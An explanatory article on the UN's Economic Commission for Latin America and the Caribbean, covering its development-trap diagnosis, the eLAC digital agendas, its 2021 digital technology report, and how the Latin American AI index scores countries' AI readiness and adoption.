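# ECLAC's reports on artificial intelligence and digital transformation in Latin America and the Caribbean

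## What is ECLAC, and what weight do its digital reports carry?

The Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC; CEPAL in Spanish) is the United Nations body that studies the region's economies and advises its governments. It is one of the UN's five regional commissions and is based in Santiago, Chile. According to ECLAC, the UN's Economic and Social Council set it up in February 1948 and added the Caribbean to its name in 1984. It mainly studies growth, trade, poverty and public finance. It began covering digital technology around 2000, and since 2005 it has served as secretariat to eLAC, a digital agenda that the region's governments renew every two or three years. The title of its main digital report first included artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024.

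### Members and powers

ECLAC has 46 member states. Thirty-three are the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. The other 13, including Germany, Japan and the United States, are countries in Asia, Europe and North America with historical, economic or cultural ties to the region. Fourteen non-independent Caribbean territories are associate members, so they can take part in meetings but cannot vote.

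Formally, ECLAC is its member states, which each have one vote and meet in full session every two years. In everyday use, the name refers to the secretariat, made up of economists, statisticians and other UN Secretariat staff whom the Secretary-General appoints. These staff write the reports, so "ECLAC recommends" usually means that UN officials recommend something, and member governments may not agree.

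ECLAC's *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (2015) allow it to carry out studies, collect and publish statistics, help governments develop coordinated policies, and address recommendations to them directly. It may take no action on any country without that government's agreement. These terms give ECLAC no power to make law, so it cannot regulate an AI company or oblige a ministry to adopt a strategy, and governments have no obligation to follow its advice. Its influence comes from the data it holds and its ability to convene ministers.

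### Growth as a change in what a country makes

The digital reports build on an older economic argument. ECLAC holds that to become rich, a country must move workers and capital into more productive and technically demanding activities, such as processing lithium instead of only mining it, rather than do more of what it already does. Economists call this structural change. ECLAC wants governments to promote it through "productive development policies", meaning public support for sectors that companies, universities and local governments help choose.

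ECLAC's *Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024) gives the supporting figures. Labour productivity, the value an average worker produces, more than doubled in the region between 1950 and 1980. It then fell by 16.5% in the 1980s and recovered slowly until the long boom in commodity prices ended in 2013. In 2023 it was still slightly below its 1980 level, while productivity in the United States had grown steadily throughout. Only five economies in the region scored above the world average in 2021 on an index of how varied and complex a country's production is.

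ECLAC adds that every country that has grown rapidly did so through new sectors or activities. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out countries that promoted new sectors without success. ECLAC also lists nine explanations that researchers have given for the region's slow growth, including lack of diversification, poor schooling, missing infrastructure, weak institutions and dependence on natural resources. ECLAC puts lack of diversification near the centre, which is a position within economics, and this shapes what it later wants from AI.

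### The three development traps

Since 2023 ECLAC has organised its diagnosis around three "development traps", which are bad conditions that reproduce themselves. ECLAC's Executive Secretary, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, set them out that year in an article in the commission's journal, *CEPAL Review*, and in 2024 ECLAC presented them to governments as its institutional diagnosis.

One trap is low capacity for growth. The region's economies grew by 5.5% a year between 1951 and 1979 but by only 0.9% a year between 2015 and 2023, less than half the pace of the 1980s, which Latin Americans remember as the "lost decade". Output per person rose by 0.2% a year between 2015 and 2023; at that rate it would take about 350 years to double. ECLAC blames low productivity growth and low investment. In the introduction it adds the movement of jobs into less productive sectors as a third cause, but in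 the second chapter the third cause is the low quality of "human resources", meaning education and skills. ECLAC connects the two in that chapter because, where few workers have the skills to use new equipment, investment raises the pay of those who do, and jobs shift from manufacturing into less productive services.

Another trap combines high inequality with low social mobility and weak social cohesion. By the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all the income), the region has been the most unequal in the world for 30 years. Its score fell from close to 50 in the early 1990s to 44.9 in 2022. Mobility improved much less, with the share of people who were poor or at risk of poverty falling from about 77% in 2010 to about 76% in 2020.

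The remaining trap is weak institutions with ineffective governance. To assess it, ECLAC relies partly on the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rank countries by how experts and survey respondents perceive their governance. The region's average for government effectiveness fell from about the 59th percentile in 2012 to about the 49th in 2022, while rich countries stayed near the 86th. ECLAC concedes that the indicators measure perceptions and that there is no definitive way to measure institutional capacity.

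Each trap feeds the others. Slow growth creates few jobs, and almost half of those are informal, outside the social security system. The pay gap then widens between a small productive sector and everyone else. This inequality slows growth, because children from poor families get worse schooling and health care and the economy loses the skills they would have had. It also weakens the state. Wealthy groups have the power to resist taxes and little reason to pay for a more capable civil service, and most other people trust public institutions too little to back reforms that require them to give something up. A weak state enforces rules unevenly, which deters investors, and its social programmes do little to reduce inequality. Slow growth also leaves it little revenue to spend on improvements.

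The links are plausible, but ECLAC has documented some better than others. For investment and growth, it cites its own analysis of 1995 to 2017, which found causation in both directions. Many of the other links rest on correlations and on studies by outside researchers. Regional averages also hide differences between countries. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic have raised productivity faster than the United States since 1950. In September 2026, ECLAC issued a press release, *¿Qué países de América Latina y el Caribe están en la trampa*, about a journal article on this unevenness and on which countries are caught in the low-growth trap.

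If the traps are linked, easing one should help ease the others, and ECLAC's later reports present AI as a way to do this. Digital tools could raise firms' productivity, widen access to health care and education, and make public offices more efficient, with each benefit addressing one of the traps. But the traps also make AI harder to adopt, because a country with few skilled workers, little investment and weak ministries is poorly prepared for a demanding technology. ECLAC lists the digital divide (unequal access to digital technology, skill in using it and benefit from it) among the region's ten structural gaps. Its officials therefore qualify their claims about AI. Opening the 2024 ministerial conference, Deputy Executive Secretary Javier Medina Vásquez said that AI could offer solutions if countries used it inclusively and effectively.

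### eLAC, the agenda that governments adopt

eLAC grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. To prepare for Tunis, the region's governments met in Rio de Janeiro in 2005 and approved a plan of action called eLAC2007, after its target year. They have replaced it at regular intervals since, as ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean* and a timeline by an ECLAC official, Dale Alexander, in *Towards a New Regional Digital Agenda*, record.

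| Year | Where ministers met | What they adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rio de Janeiro | eLAC2007 |
| 2008 | San Salvador | eLAC2010 |
| 2010 | Lima | eLAC2015 |
| 2013 | Montevideo | Work plan for 2013–2015 |
| 2015 | Mexico City | eLAC2018 |
| 2018 | Cartagena | eLAC2020 |
| 2020 | Online, with Ecuador in the chair | eLAC2022 |
| 2022 | Montevideo | eLAC2024 |
| 2024 | Santiago | eLAC2026 |
| 2026 | São Paulo | eLAC2028 |

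Early cycles varied in length. The Lima plan was to run for five years, and governments added a work plan halfway through. Since 2018 each agenda has lasted two years.

As technical secretariat, ECLAC produces studies and indicators, supports the working groups in which countries cooperate between conferences, and helps to organise each conference and the preparatory meeting before it. Government delegates receive a proposed text and can change it before adopting it. The proposal that Alexander presented ahead of the Santiago conference had 35 objectives, and the agenda adopted there had 38. Companies and civil society groups can attend, and staff of Google and Amazon Web Services spoke on panels in Santiago, but only governments adopt the agenda.

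Not every government takes part. ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025) lists 22 of the region's 33 countries as present in Santiago, with Argentina and Venezuela among the absent. Rodríguez's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) reports that 24 countries approved eLAC2028 in São Paulo in early December 2026 and that Brazil took the chair.

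An eLAC agenda is a political commitment and is not legally binding. ECLAC's press release *Países de la región aprobaron la Agenda Digital para América Latina* (2022) describes the agenda as "a set of policy priorities and actions at the regional level". The ministerial conference, a board of presiding officers, a contact point in each country and the working groups handle follow-up. They are responsible for evaluating, coordinating, exchanging experience and building skills, but none of them can penalise a government that does nothing. The conference also judges whether countries have met the objectives, so governments assess their own progress, largely with indicators that ECLAC supplies.

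In a submission to a UN review, ECLAC (2024) named limited resources, poor coordination and a lack of political will among the obstacles to carrying out what the world summit had agreed. An objective in an eLAC agenda is good evidence of what governments were willing to endorse together, but it doesn't reliably indicate that any one of them has a budget or a law to support it.

### Whose view each publication expresses

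Position documents carry the most institutional weight of any documents ECLAC's staff write. ECLAC issues them in its own name and presents them to governments at a session or a ministerial conference. One example is *Development Traps*, which many ECLAC divisions and offices prepared. The Executive Secretary coordinated the drafting, and ECLAC put the document forward for governments to consider. ABC Color's *Cepal pone sobre la mesa desafíos de Latinoamérica y Caribe* (2026) reported that ECLAC offered a new proposal on managing the region's transformations when it opened its next session in the Dominican Republic in October 2026.

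ECLAC's position document on AI and the development traps sets out what its staff think governments should do, and is not government policy. ECLAC presented it at the Santiago conference under agenda item 3. Under item 7, the governments present adopted eLAC2026, a political declaration and a short agreement, but not the position document. eLAC2026 records what those governments agreed to say.

ECLAC also publishes a series called Project Documents, often with outside funding or partners. These carry the names of individual authors, and the views in them are the authors' own. Many of the detailed estimates about AI and jobs or growth appear in such papers, and press coverage easily misattributes them to ECLAC. The recommended citation near the front of a publication shows whether to attribute it to ECLAC or to individual authors. ECLAC can also adopt figures from a Project Document as its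 own, as it did with the figures on income groups in *Development Traps*.

ECLAC and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produce the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which measures how prepared countries are for AI. A country's score depends on the indicators the two bodies chose and how they weighted them. The index is not part of the eLAC agenda that governments adopt, but *La Agenda Digital Regional eLAC*, an April 2026 presentation by Llinás Vargas, head of ECLAC's productive development division, lists it among the monitoring tools that support eLAC.

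The main publications since 2021 are:

- 2021: *Digital technologies for a new future*, a report by ECLAC.
- 2022: *A digital path for sustainable development in Latin America and the Caribbean*, ECLAC's position document for the Montevideo conference.
- 2022: eLAC2024, the agenda that governments adopted in Montevideo.
- 2023 onward: the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, by ECLAC and CENIA.
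- 2024: *Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean*, ECLAC's position document for its 40th session.
- 2024: *Overcoming Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean in the Digital Age*, ECLAC's position document for the Santiago conference.
- 2024: eLAC2026, the agenda that governments adopted in Santiago.
- 2026: eLAC2028, the agenda that governments adopted in São Paulo, and the documents that ECLAC presented there.

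## What did "Digital technologies for a new future" argue in 2021?

ECLAC's *Digital technologies for a new future*, published in Spanish as *Tecnologías digitales para un nuevo futuro* (2021), argues that digital technology could make the region more productive and more equal, but will not do so by itself. Poor households and small companies have the least money and skill to use it, so ECLAC warned that without public policy it could reinforce existing exclusion. Four chapters apply this argument to sustainability, households, companies and government.

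ECLAC wrote the paper during the COVID-19 pandemic and discussed its proposals with governments at the online ministerial conference in November 2020. At the time, ECLAC estimated that the region's output had shrunk by 7.7%, that more than 2.7 million companies had closed and that over 45 million more people would fall into poverty.

The 2021 report brought together much that ECLAC had already published. *Datos, algoritmos y políticas* ("Data, algorithms and policies"), its report for the 2018 conference, described the traditional and digital economies merging into one system, while institutions and laws had yet to adapt. A 2020 special report on universal access during the pandemic supplied the estimates of who could work from home. *Construir un nuevo futuro* ("Building a new future"), a longer report from October 2020, supplied the estimated cost of a basic set of devices and connections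 for households.

### Emissions, 5G and data centres

ECLAC divided the digital revolution into stages. A "connected economy" of Internet access came first, then a "digital economy" of platforms selling goods and services. The region was entering a "digitalized economy", in which farms, factories and public offices build their operations around data. ECLAC expected this to both help and harm the environment.

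"Digital technologies for a new future" cited a 2015 estimate by the Global e-Sustainability Initiative, a technology industry body, that digital tools could cut global emissions by 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2030. It also cited research that put the digital sector's own emissions at 730 million tonnes in 2015, up from 620 million in 2007. Emissions per gigabyte sent over networks had fallen from 7 kg to 0.8 kg in those years, but traffic had grown faster. The savings estimate is less solid than the footprint figures because it is an industry forecast that assumes wide adoption, while the footprint figures describe past emissions. They end well before companies began building data centres for today's AI. ECLAC concluded that digital development had so far maintained, or even worsened, a pattern of growth that uses a lot of energy and raw materials.

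The chapter's largest economic claim is about 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, which ECLAC expected to connect machines and sensors as well as phones. The numbers come from a 2019 study for the consultancy Telecom Advisory Services, in which Katz and Cabello modelled two ways of upgrading mobile networks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Cabello was also a consultant on ECLAC's report.

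| | Cities and suburbs only | Areas with 95% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Added output up to 2030 | $230 billion | $293 billion |
| Investment over seven years | $51 billion | $120 billion |
| Rise in operators' yearly capital spending | 10% | 40% |

Most of the added output comes from spillovers, such as better public services and more efficient factories, so it depends on people and companies finding uses for the network. In the table, extending good coverage from the cities to almost everyone adds about $63 billion of output but costs an additional $69 billion or so. A phone company captures only part of the output its network makes possible, so on these figures it has little commercial reason to build in the countryside.

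ECLAC suggested that operators share masts and other infrastructure to cut costs, and warned that regulators would then have to watch more closely for collusion and other anti-competitive behaviour. It also wanted more data centres. Argentina, with 44 million people, had 30,000 square metres of data centre space in 2019, as much as the city of Austin, Texas. ECLAC's broader recommendation was a "big push for sustainability", meaning heavy investment to develop a digital industry in the region, spread the technology to companies and governments, and give everyone access.

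### The digital divide in numbers

In 2019, 66.7% of people in the region used the Internet. ECLAC called the speed of growth in Internet use remarkable, but that growth had come almost entirely through mobile phones. Between 2010 and the end of the decade, mobile broadband subscriptions rose from about 7 to 73 per 100 people, while fixed broadband subscriptions only doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3. A fixed line usually serves a whole household, so the fixed broadband figure understates how many people have access. Even so, the reliance on mobile phones matters because a smartphone is a poor tool for schoolwork or office work.

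| Measure | Latin America and the Caribbean | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people, 2019 | 73.1 | 97.4 (Europe) |
| Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, 2019 | 13.3 | 31.9 (Europe) |
| 15-year-olds with Internet at home, 2018 | 79% (10 countries) | 92% (OECD average) |
| 15-year-olds with a desktop computer at home, 2018 | 61% (10 countries) | 82% (OECD average) |
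| Adults who are good at solving problems with digital tools | 14.5% in Chile, 5.3% in Ecuador | 29.8% (OECD average) |

Internet access differed by income within each country, and the differences between countries were just as large. A household in the poorest fifth of Costa Rica's population was more likely to have Internet access than one in the richest fifth of Bolivia's. ECLAC compared urban and rural households in ten countries between roughly 2010 and 2018 and found that the gap in access had widened in all but Uruguay and Costa Rica. In some countries it had doubled, generally because access had spread faster in the cities. Children under 13 and people over 65 used the Internet least in most countries. Indigenous and Afrodescendent people had less access than the rest of the population, by margins that varied greatly between countries.

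Connections were also slow. ECLAC considered 25 megabits per second the minimum for doing several demanding tasks at once, such as a video class and a video meeting in the same home. In September 2020, average mobile speeds exceeded that speed in only six countries. Average fixed speeds reached it in 11, but few people there had a fixed line.

Because of these gaps, about 40% of the region's students were not equipped to continue online when schools closed during the pandemic, ECLAC and the Organization of Ibero-American States estimated. In seven countries, between 70% and 80% of 15-year-olds from the best-off quarter of families had a laptop at home, compared with 10% to 20% of those from the worst-off quarter. The divide was even sharper in remote work. Using household surveys from seven countries, ECLAC estimated that 70% of workers in the richest fifth could do their jobs from home,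 compared with only 3% in the poorest fifth. Better connections alone would not have narrowed this divide much, since many low-paid jobs must be done in person.

Besides network infrastructure, ECLAC therefore recommended training in digital skills, a redesign of social protection, and labour rules for people who work through delivery and transport apps. Downloads of these apps had risen by more than 50% in many countries during lockdowns, and the workers had no specific legal protection.

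### A basic digital basket for every household

ECLAC's most concrete proposal was a "basic digital basket" containing a laptop, a smartphone, a tablet, and mobile and fixed broadband plans. The basket was meant to address what ECLAC calls a demand gap, in which people in many places were offline because they could not afford the service or a device, even though networks already covered them.

To cost it, ECLAC collected prices for the plans and devices and estimated what it would take to supply the households that had no connection. It then expressed the total as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). In outline, the sum is:

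Share of GDP = (unconnected households × monthly cost of one basket) ÷ monthly GDP

In a hypothetical country with 2 million unconnected households, a basket that costs $50 a month and a GDP of $120 billion a year, the baskets would cost $100 million a month, or 1% of the monthly GDP of $10 billion. ECLAC did not publish the prices and household numbers behind each country's result alongside the proposal, so readers cannot use the report to repeat this calculation for a real country.

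"Digital technologies for a new future" gave two different totals for the necessary investment. One was around 1% of GDP on average. The other was an average of 1.8% across the 11 countries studied, where the cost ranged from 0.32% to 7.29% of GDP. Judging by the order of ECLAC's chart, the cost was highest in Bolivia and lowest in Chile. Different ways of averaging may explain the discrepancy. If 1.8% is a simple average, the most expensive country accounts for much of it, and the other ten average about 1.25%. An average that gave more weight to large economies could be lower still. The range is more useful than either average, because a programme that costs 0.3% of GDP is an ordinary budget item, while most governments could not afford one that costs 7%.

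The figures also depend on how long ECLAC assumed the devices would last, which it does not state. A laptop's monthly cost is a third as much if its price is spread over three years instead of one.

ECLAC proposed subsidies for low-income households, funded partly by the universal access funds to which phone companies in many countries must contribute. In a trial with conditions attached, regulators could let companies spend some of that money directly on connecting poor households. Governments could temporarily cut import duties and sales tax on approved devices, and work with manufacturers to make cheap ones in the region. ECLAC also suggested letting people visit education, health and government sites without using up their data allowance. It was willing to relax net neutrality, the rule that operators treat all traffic alike, to allow this. A regional fund to pay for infrastructure and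 access was also proposed at the 2020 ministerial conference.

### Why small companies matter most for productivity

Between 2000 and 2019 most of the region's economic growth came from having more workers, whereas in China, India and South Korea it came mainly from each worker producing more. ECLAC blames an economy concentrated in farming, mining and fishing, which export a lot but pass on little technology to other sectors. It also points to the gap between large and small companies.

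| Company size | Output per worker in Latin America, as % of large companies, 2016 | Same measure in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 46% | 76% |
| Small | 23% | 58% |
| Micro | 6% | 42% |

According to ECLAC, digital technology can help a company cut its operating costs, use data to make better decisions, reach customers and suppliers more easily, and create new kinds of business. The third chapter describes these benefits in farming, manufacturing and retail. On a farm, for example, sensors measure soil moisture and switch on irrigation, satellite images show which part of a field needs fertilizer, and the farmer sells the crop through an online marketplace. ECLAC also gives results from individual companies. Renault's factory in Curitiba, Brazil, raised productivity by 18% without large capital spending after it connected its workers, suppliers and customers on one platform.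 MODEC, which operates floating oil platforms off Rio de Janeiro, cut downtime by 65% by predicting equipment failures.

These are large multinationals with engineers and money, so they show what is possible at the top of the table above but very little about a shop with three employees. The statistical evidence is also limited. ECLAC found a close relationship across countries between productivity and an index of how readily an economy adopts technology, but rich countries can afford more technology, so this does not establish which causes which.

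ECLAC acknowledged that digitalization does not always coincide with faster productivity growth in national statistics, particularly during a transition. Some of the gains go to consumers through lower prices, and some companies win customers from others without adding much to total output. ECLAC concluded that helping companies buy technology would not be enough without wider structural change.

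### Platforms, data and a regional digital market

The fourth chapter, on governance, starts with what ECLAC called an "excessive" concentration of economic and political power in about twenty large technology corporations from two or three countries. ECLAC attributed this partly to economies of scope. A platform that already has customers and their data can add another service more cheaply than a newcomer can start one, so the leader tends to take most of the market.

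The effects also reach businesses that are not digital. A delivery app comes between a restaurant and its customers and can come to control their relationship. A farm software supplier can gain bargaining power over farmers. ECLAC therefore placed competition policy, privacy and data security at the centre of digital agendas, which until then might have looked like plans for cables and computers. It wanted these agendas to have authority across ministries, since a telecommunications ministry cannot set competition, tax, health and trade policy alone.

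ECLAC asked countries to agree on standards for protecting personal data, rights and accessibility online. Such standards affect services as well as rights. For example, a clinic that treats patients remotely needs their records, and patients need to trust whoever holds them. In a World Health Organization survey of 15 countries in the region, 11 had a national electronic health record system in 2015, but only four had a policy on the use of large-scale health data.

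National laws can conflict when data crosses borders, because a message or a payment can involve a user in one country, a company in another and a server in a third. In 2020, ECLAC and the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, an international organisation that works on such conflicts, published a report on their status in the region.

ECLAC proposed a regional digital market to address fragmentation, with common or compatible rules that would let digital goods, services and data move between countries. A start-up in Uruguay, for instance, could then sell in Peru without rebuilding its product to meet different privacy and consumer rules. ECLAC wanted to build the market through existing trade blocs, such as Mercosur and the Pacific Alliance, and through closer cooperation under eLAC, and did not propose a new institution like the European Union to run it. This is politically easier than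 starting from nothing, but the blocs have different members and rules, and agreement within each bloc would still leave barriers between them.

### How much of the report was about AI

AI appears throughout the report, but not in any chapter or section title. ECLAC describes it as a general-purpose technology, one that can change many industries as electricity did, and then places it in a list of eight that also includes 3D printing, blockchain and virtual reality. The longest treatment of AI is a table of its uses in the pandemic, including early warnings of outbreaks, diagnosis from medical scans and chatbots that sorted patients by urgency.

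Nearly all the examples involve recognising patterns or making predictions. The Argentine oil company YPF used machine learning to adjust its pumps, and the hotel chain Barceló used it to predict which guests would cancel. ECLAC's estimates do not include systems that write text or software, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Its 2021 figures on the benefits of technology are therefore poor evidence about what current AI might do for the region.

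The successor, ECLAC's *A digital path for sustainable development in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2022), dealt a little more directly with AI. It included a map of national AI strategies and data on how common AI skills were in different countries. It also gave far more space to digital skills, the labour market and digital government, added a framework for data governance, and closed with a full chapter of policy recommendations. It used the household basket again, but compared its cost in six countries with the income of the poorest fifth of households. This comparison better shows whether a family could afford the basket, though the share of GDP is more useful for judging what a government would have to spend.

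### What has changed since

ECLAC presented its newest assessment, *Estado de la transformación digital en América Latina y el Caribe* ("State of digital transformation in Latin America and the Caribbean"), in São Paulo in December 2026. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) lists it among five documents for the conference. The assessment reviews progress under eLAC2026 and prepares for eLAC2028. Other figures from 2026 suggest that the region has made much more progress on mobile access and speed than on inequality.

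The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, scores countries from 0 to 100 on whether people can get an affordable connection of adequate quality. TeleSemana's *Conectividad universal vs. significativa* (2026) reports that Chile and Uruguay lead the region with more than 90 points, compared with a world average of 79. The average for the 151 economies with comparable data rose from 74 in 2023 to 80 in 2026. The index doesn't include fixed broadband subscriptions or digital skills, which were two of the region's weakest points in 2021.

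Progress has been uneven in Colombia, for example. In the second quarter of 2026, the country had 92 mobile Internet connections per 100 people but only 20 fixed ones, according to TeleSemana's *Colombia mantiene la brecha entre Internet fijo y móvil* (2026). Bogotá had 32 fixed connections per 100 people. Fixed connections have become much faster, with an average download speed of about 259 megabits per second, ten times the minimum that ECLAC had used. About a fifth of mobile connections ran on 5G, which ECLAC had expected to begin spreading through the region in 2021.

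The income gap in Internet access remains wide. ECLAC's *Inequality and Digital Inclusion*, a note from July 2026, reported that connectivity had risen very unevenly between and within countries. In Paraguay, 83% of households in the richest fifth had Internet access, compared with only 12% in a disadvantaged group.

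## How far has AI spread in the region, and what does ECLAC expect it to do for growth?

Many people in Latin America and the Caribbean use AI, but most companies have not adopted it. ECLAC and Chile's CENIA presented the newest figures in October 2026, in the fourth edition of their AI index, ILIA. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that 27.6% of large companies have adopted AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized companies and 6.8% of small ones. The low adoption among small companies is a problem for ECLAC's hopes of faster growth, because they are the furthest behind in productivity.

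The index also gives each of 20 countries a score out of 100 and sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Score | Countries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | Above 60 | Chile (71.4), Brazil (68.4), Uruguay (67.0) |
| Adopters | 35 to 60 | Colombia (56.8), Costa Rica (56.0), Argentina (55.6), Panama (39.3) and others |
| Explorers | Below 35 | Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Paraguay, Venezuela |

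The Panamanian score comes from La Estrella de Panamá's *¿Qué lugar ocupa Panamá en inteligencia artificial?* (2026), which lists infrastructure, research and specialised talent among the country's gaps.

### How raw data become a score

Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, explain the method behind the third edition, which covered 19 countries. They start with more than 100 sub-indicators, such as the share of homes with Internet access, and adjust many of them for population. They then convert each one to a common scale:

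Score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The scale is reversed for measures such as the price of broadband, where lower is better. Sub-indicators combine into indicators, which combine into three dimensions. Chile's total for 2025 was calculated as follows.

| Dimension | What it covers | Weight | Chile's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | Infrastructure, data, talent | 40% | 65.18 | 26.07 |
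| Research, development and adoption | Research, innovation, use of AI | 35% | 67.65 | 23.68 |
| Governance | Strategy, international ties, regulation | 25% | 83.24 | 20.81 |
| Total | | | | 70.56 |

One sub-indicator behind the second row is the number of people who use generative AI apps, which produce text or images, as a share of mobile subscribers. Uruguay had the highest share, about 34.1%, and so scored 100. Chile had 4.6 million users, about 33.4% of its subscribers, and scored 97.7. That score is roughly Chile's share as a percentage of Uruguay's, which suggests that the scale starts at a share of zero.

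Chile's generative AI score of 78.75 is the simple average of its scores for the number of app users, time spent in the apps and money spent on them. Averaging that with the scores for industry (39.28), government (69.67) and visits to AI websites (75.46) gives an adoption score of 65.79. Adoption counts for 30% of its dimension, research (82.18) for 40%, and innovation and development (50.15) for the other 30%, so Chile scores 67.65 on the dimension. After all the weighting, the number of app users adds less than one point to Chile's total.

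On this scale, a score of 100 usually means the best in the region, which may be far from the best in the world. The 2026 edition therefore adds data for Estonia, Germany, Portugal, Singapore and Spain. Brazil has 92% of the region's AI processing capacity, and Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil.

### What the weights reward

A country can gain more points for planning AI policy than for using AI. One part of the governance dimension covers a country's AI strategy, the institutions in charge of it and public involvement. This part makes up 12.5% of the total score, while adoption by industry, government and individuals together makes up 10.5%. Chile scored 94.44 out of 100 on the governance part, although Soto and colleagues note that its strategy does not specify a total budget. Uruguay's strategy does not specify one either.

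El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) reports that 85% of the countries had a national AI strategy in 2026, but only Brazil and Colombia had a budget to carry theirs out. The 2025 edition counted only nine countries with a strategy, so the 2026 figure may be based on a broader definition.

The industry indicator is also weak, because it does not measure AI. Chile's score is the average of three figures on employment in high-technology sectors and on how much of its manufacturing uses medium or high technology. Venezuela ranked third in the region, with 72.96, although its Internet users visit AI websites less than those in any other country with data.

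In 2024, ECLAC and CENIA calculated adoption from industry (60%) and government (40%) alone. In 2025 they switched to four equally weighted parts, which gave Chile 65.79 and Venezuela 35.17. Applying the old weights to the same 2025 scores would give Chile 51.4 and Venezuela 49.0, shrinking the gap from 31 points to about two. Chile's total score would fall by only 1.5 points because adoption has little weight in it. But differences of that size can decide a ranking, since in 2026 1.4 points separated Brazil from Uruguay and 1.2 separated Colombia from Argentina.

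When a country has no data for a sub-indicator, Soto and colleagues estimate the value from related figures or use the value from the country with the closest income per person. Some of these choices look doubtful. They predict missing values for English proficiency from population size alone. They also list Venezuela's income per person as about $15,900, close to Costa Rica's. That figure appears to predate the collapse of Venezuela's economy. As a check, 70 advisers from 18 countries help collect data, and they had ten days to comment on the 2025 draft.

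### Can the editions be compared?

Scores from different years are not directly comparable, as Soto and colleagues note for 2024 and 2025. ILIA's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index* (2023) covered 12 countries, the next two editions covered 19, and the fourth added Trinidad and Tobago. The fourth edition also added a measure of whether people can afford paid AI tools and broadened its measures of computing power and professional skills. Even with no other changes, adding a country with the highest or lowest value on a sub-indicator would shift every other country's score.

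Newspapers still compare the editions. *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* (Salazar Gaitán, 2026) reports that Colombia scored one point higher than in 2025, but a change that small could easily come from the method. Rankings are somewhat more comparable across editions, and *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) notes that Chile has come first in all four.

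The 2024 scores as first published are unusable because the team later found errors in its spreadsheets. It had left two sub-indicators on conference papers out of the research score and counted research a second time under innovation. Because some cells had shifted, it had also divided some countries' numbers of "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) by the wrong country's population.

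| | 2024 as published | 2024 corrected | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 73.07 | 70.19 | 70.56 |
| Brazil | 69.30 | 64.27 | Above 60 |
| Regional average | 42.08 | 39.24 | 42.98 |

Chile appears to have lost 2.5 points in 2025 when the published figure is used, but it gained 0.4 with the corrected one. Soto and colleagues published the corrections in full and moved much of the work from spreadsheets to code. Their table of corrected unicorn scores still looks wrong, because it gives Cuba, which has no unicorns, the same score of 39.27 as Brazil, which has 17. The effect on the totals would be small, since this is one of more than 100 sub-indicators.

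### What people use AI for

ECLAC's *Latin America and the Caribbean Accelerate the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the region accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI websites but only 11% of the world's Internet users. Internet users in the region therefore make about 27% more of these visits than the world average. This comparison may overstate the region's relative use if the traffic data miss visits in countries such as China, where people mostly use domestic services.

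Visits to AI services vary greatly within the region. In April 2025, Peru had 6.0 visits per Internet user, nearly twice the regional average of 3.1, while Mexico had 2.1 and Venezuela 1.1. Peru's lead shows that AI use can spread quickly in a country that is not among the pioneers.

ECLAC and CENIA use web traffic to measure AI use because official statistics are lacking. But visits are a poor sign of productive use, since a student's homework question counts as much as an engineer's calculation. The measure also leaves out mobile apps, which the index counts separately. ECLAC's Digital Development Observatory complements the index with more than 85 indicators in 12 areas of digital transformation, which it has collected since 2024.

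Sites that generate text received 69% of the region's visits to AI websites, and sites for images, audio and video received 19%. Sites that automate business processes received 6%, and personal assistants 4%. Visits to more technical services, such as development platforms and the interfaces that let programmers build AI into their own software, averaged 0.68 per user, compared with 2.39 for generative AI. ECLAC concluded that people in the region mainly use ready-made tools that require little technical skill. These figures are old for a fast-changing technology, and the mix may have shifted since.

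### Why use by workers has not become use by companies

In Cooperativa's *CENIA* (2026), Sebastián Adasme, head of studies at CENIA and one of the index's coordinators, called the 2026 result somewhat paradoxical because workers use ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for their own tasks, while their employers have not built AI into how the company works. Adasme argued that this use will not visibly affect productivity until companies reorganise around AI. CENIA is now studying how use turns into productivity, which he said is hard to measure.

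If an accountant finishes a report in one hour instead of three but the company still bills, staffs and schedules as before, its output may not change. The two hours the employee gained will probably not show up in national statistics.

Data from Mexico suggest that adoption by larger companies can rise fast. Among companies with more than 100 workers, 48.5% used at least one AI tool in June 2026, up from 24.3% in September 2025, according to central bank figures in Inversor Latam's *El uso de IA en empresas se duplicó en nueve meses* (2026). Only 39.1% had noticed a positive effect on sales per worker, but this figure reflects the companies' own impressions, and those that had adopted AI a few months earlier had had little time to see an effect. The Mexican adoption rate is much higher than ILIA's 27.6% for large companies across the region, but it includes companies that use only one tool,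 and the two sources may define large companies differently.

Uruguay leads the region in adoption by companies of all three sizes. It is also one of the best connected countries and has the most software developers per person in the region, so its lead is hard to attribute to any one policy.

### Plenty of data, but little that developers can use

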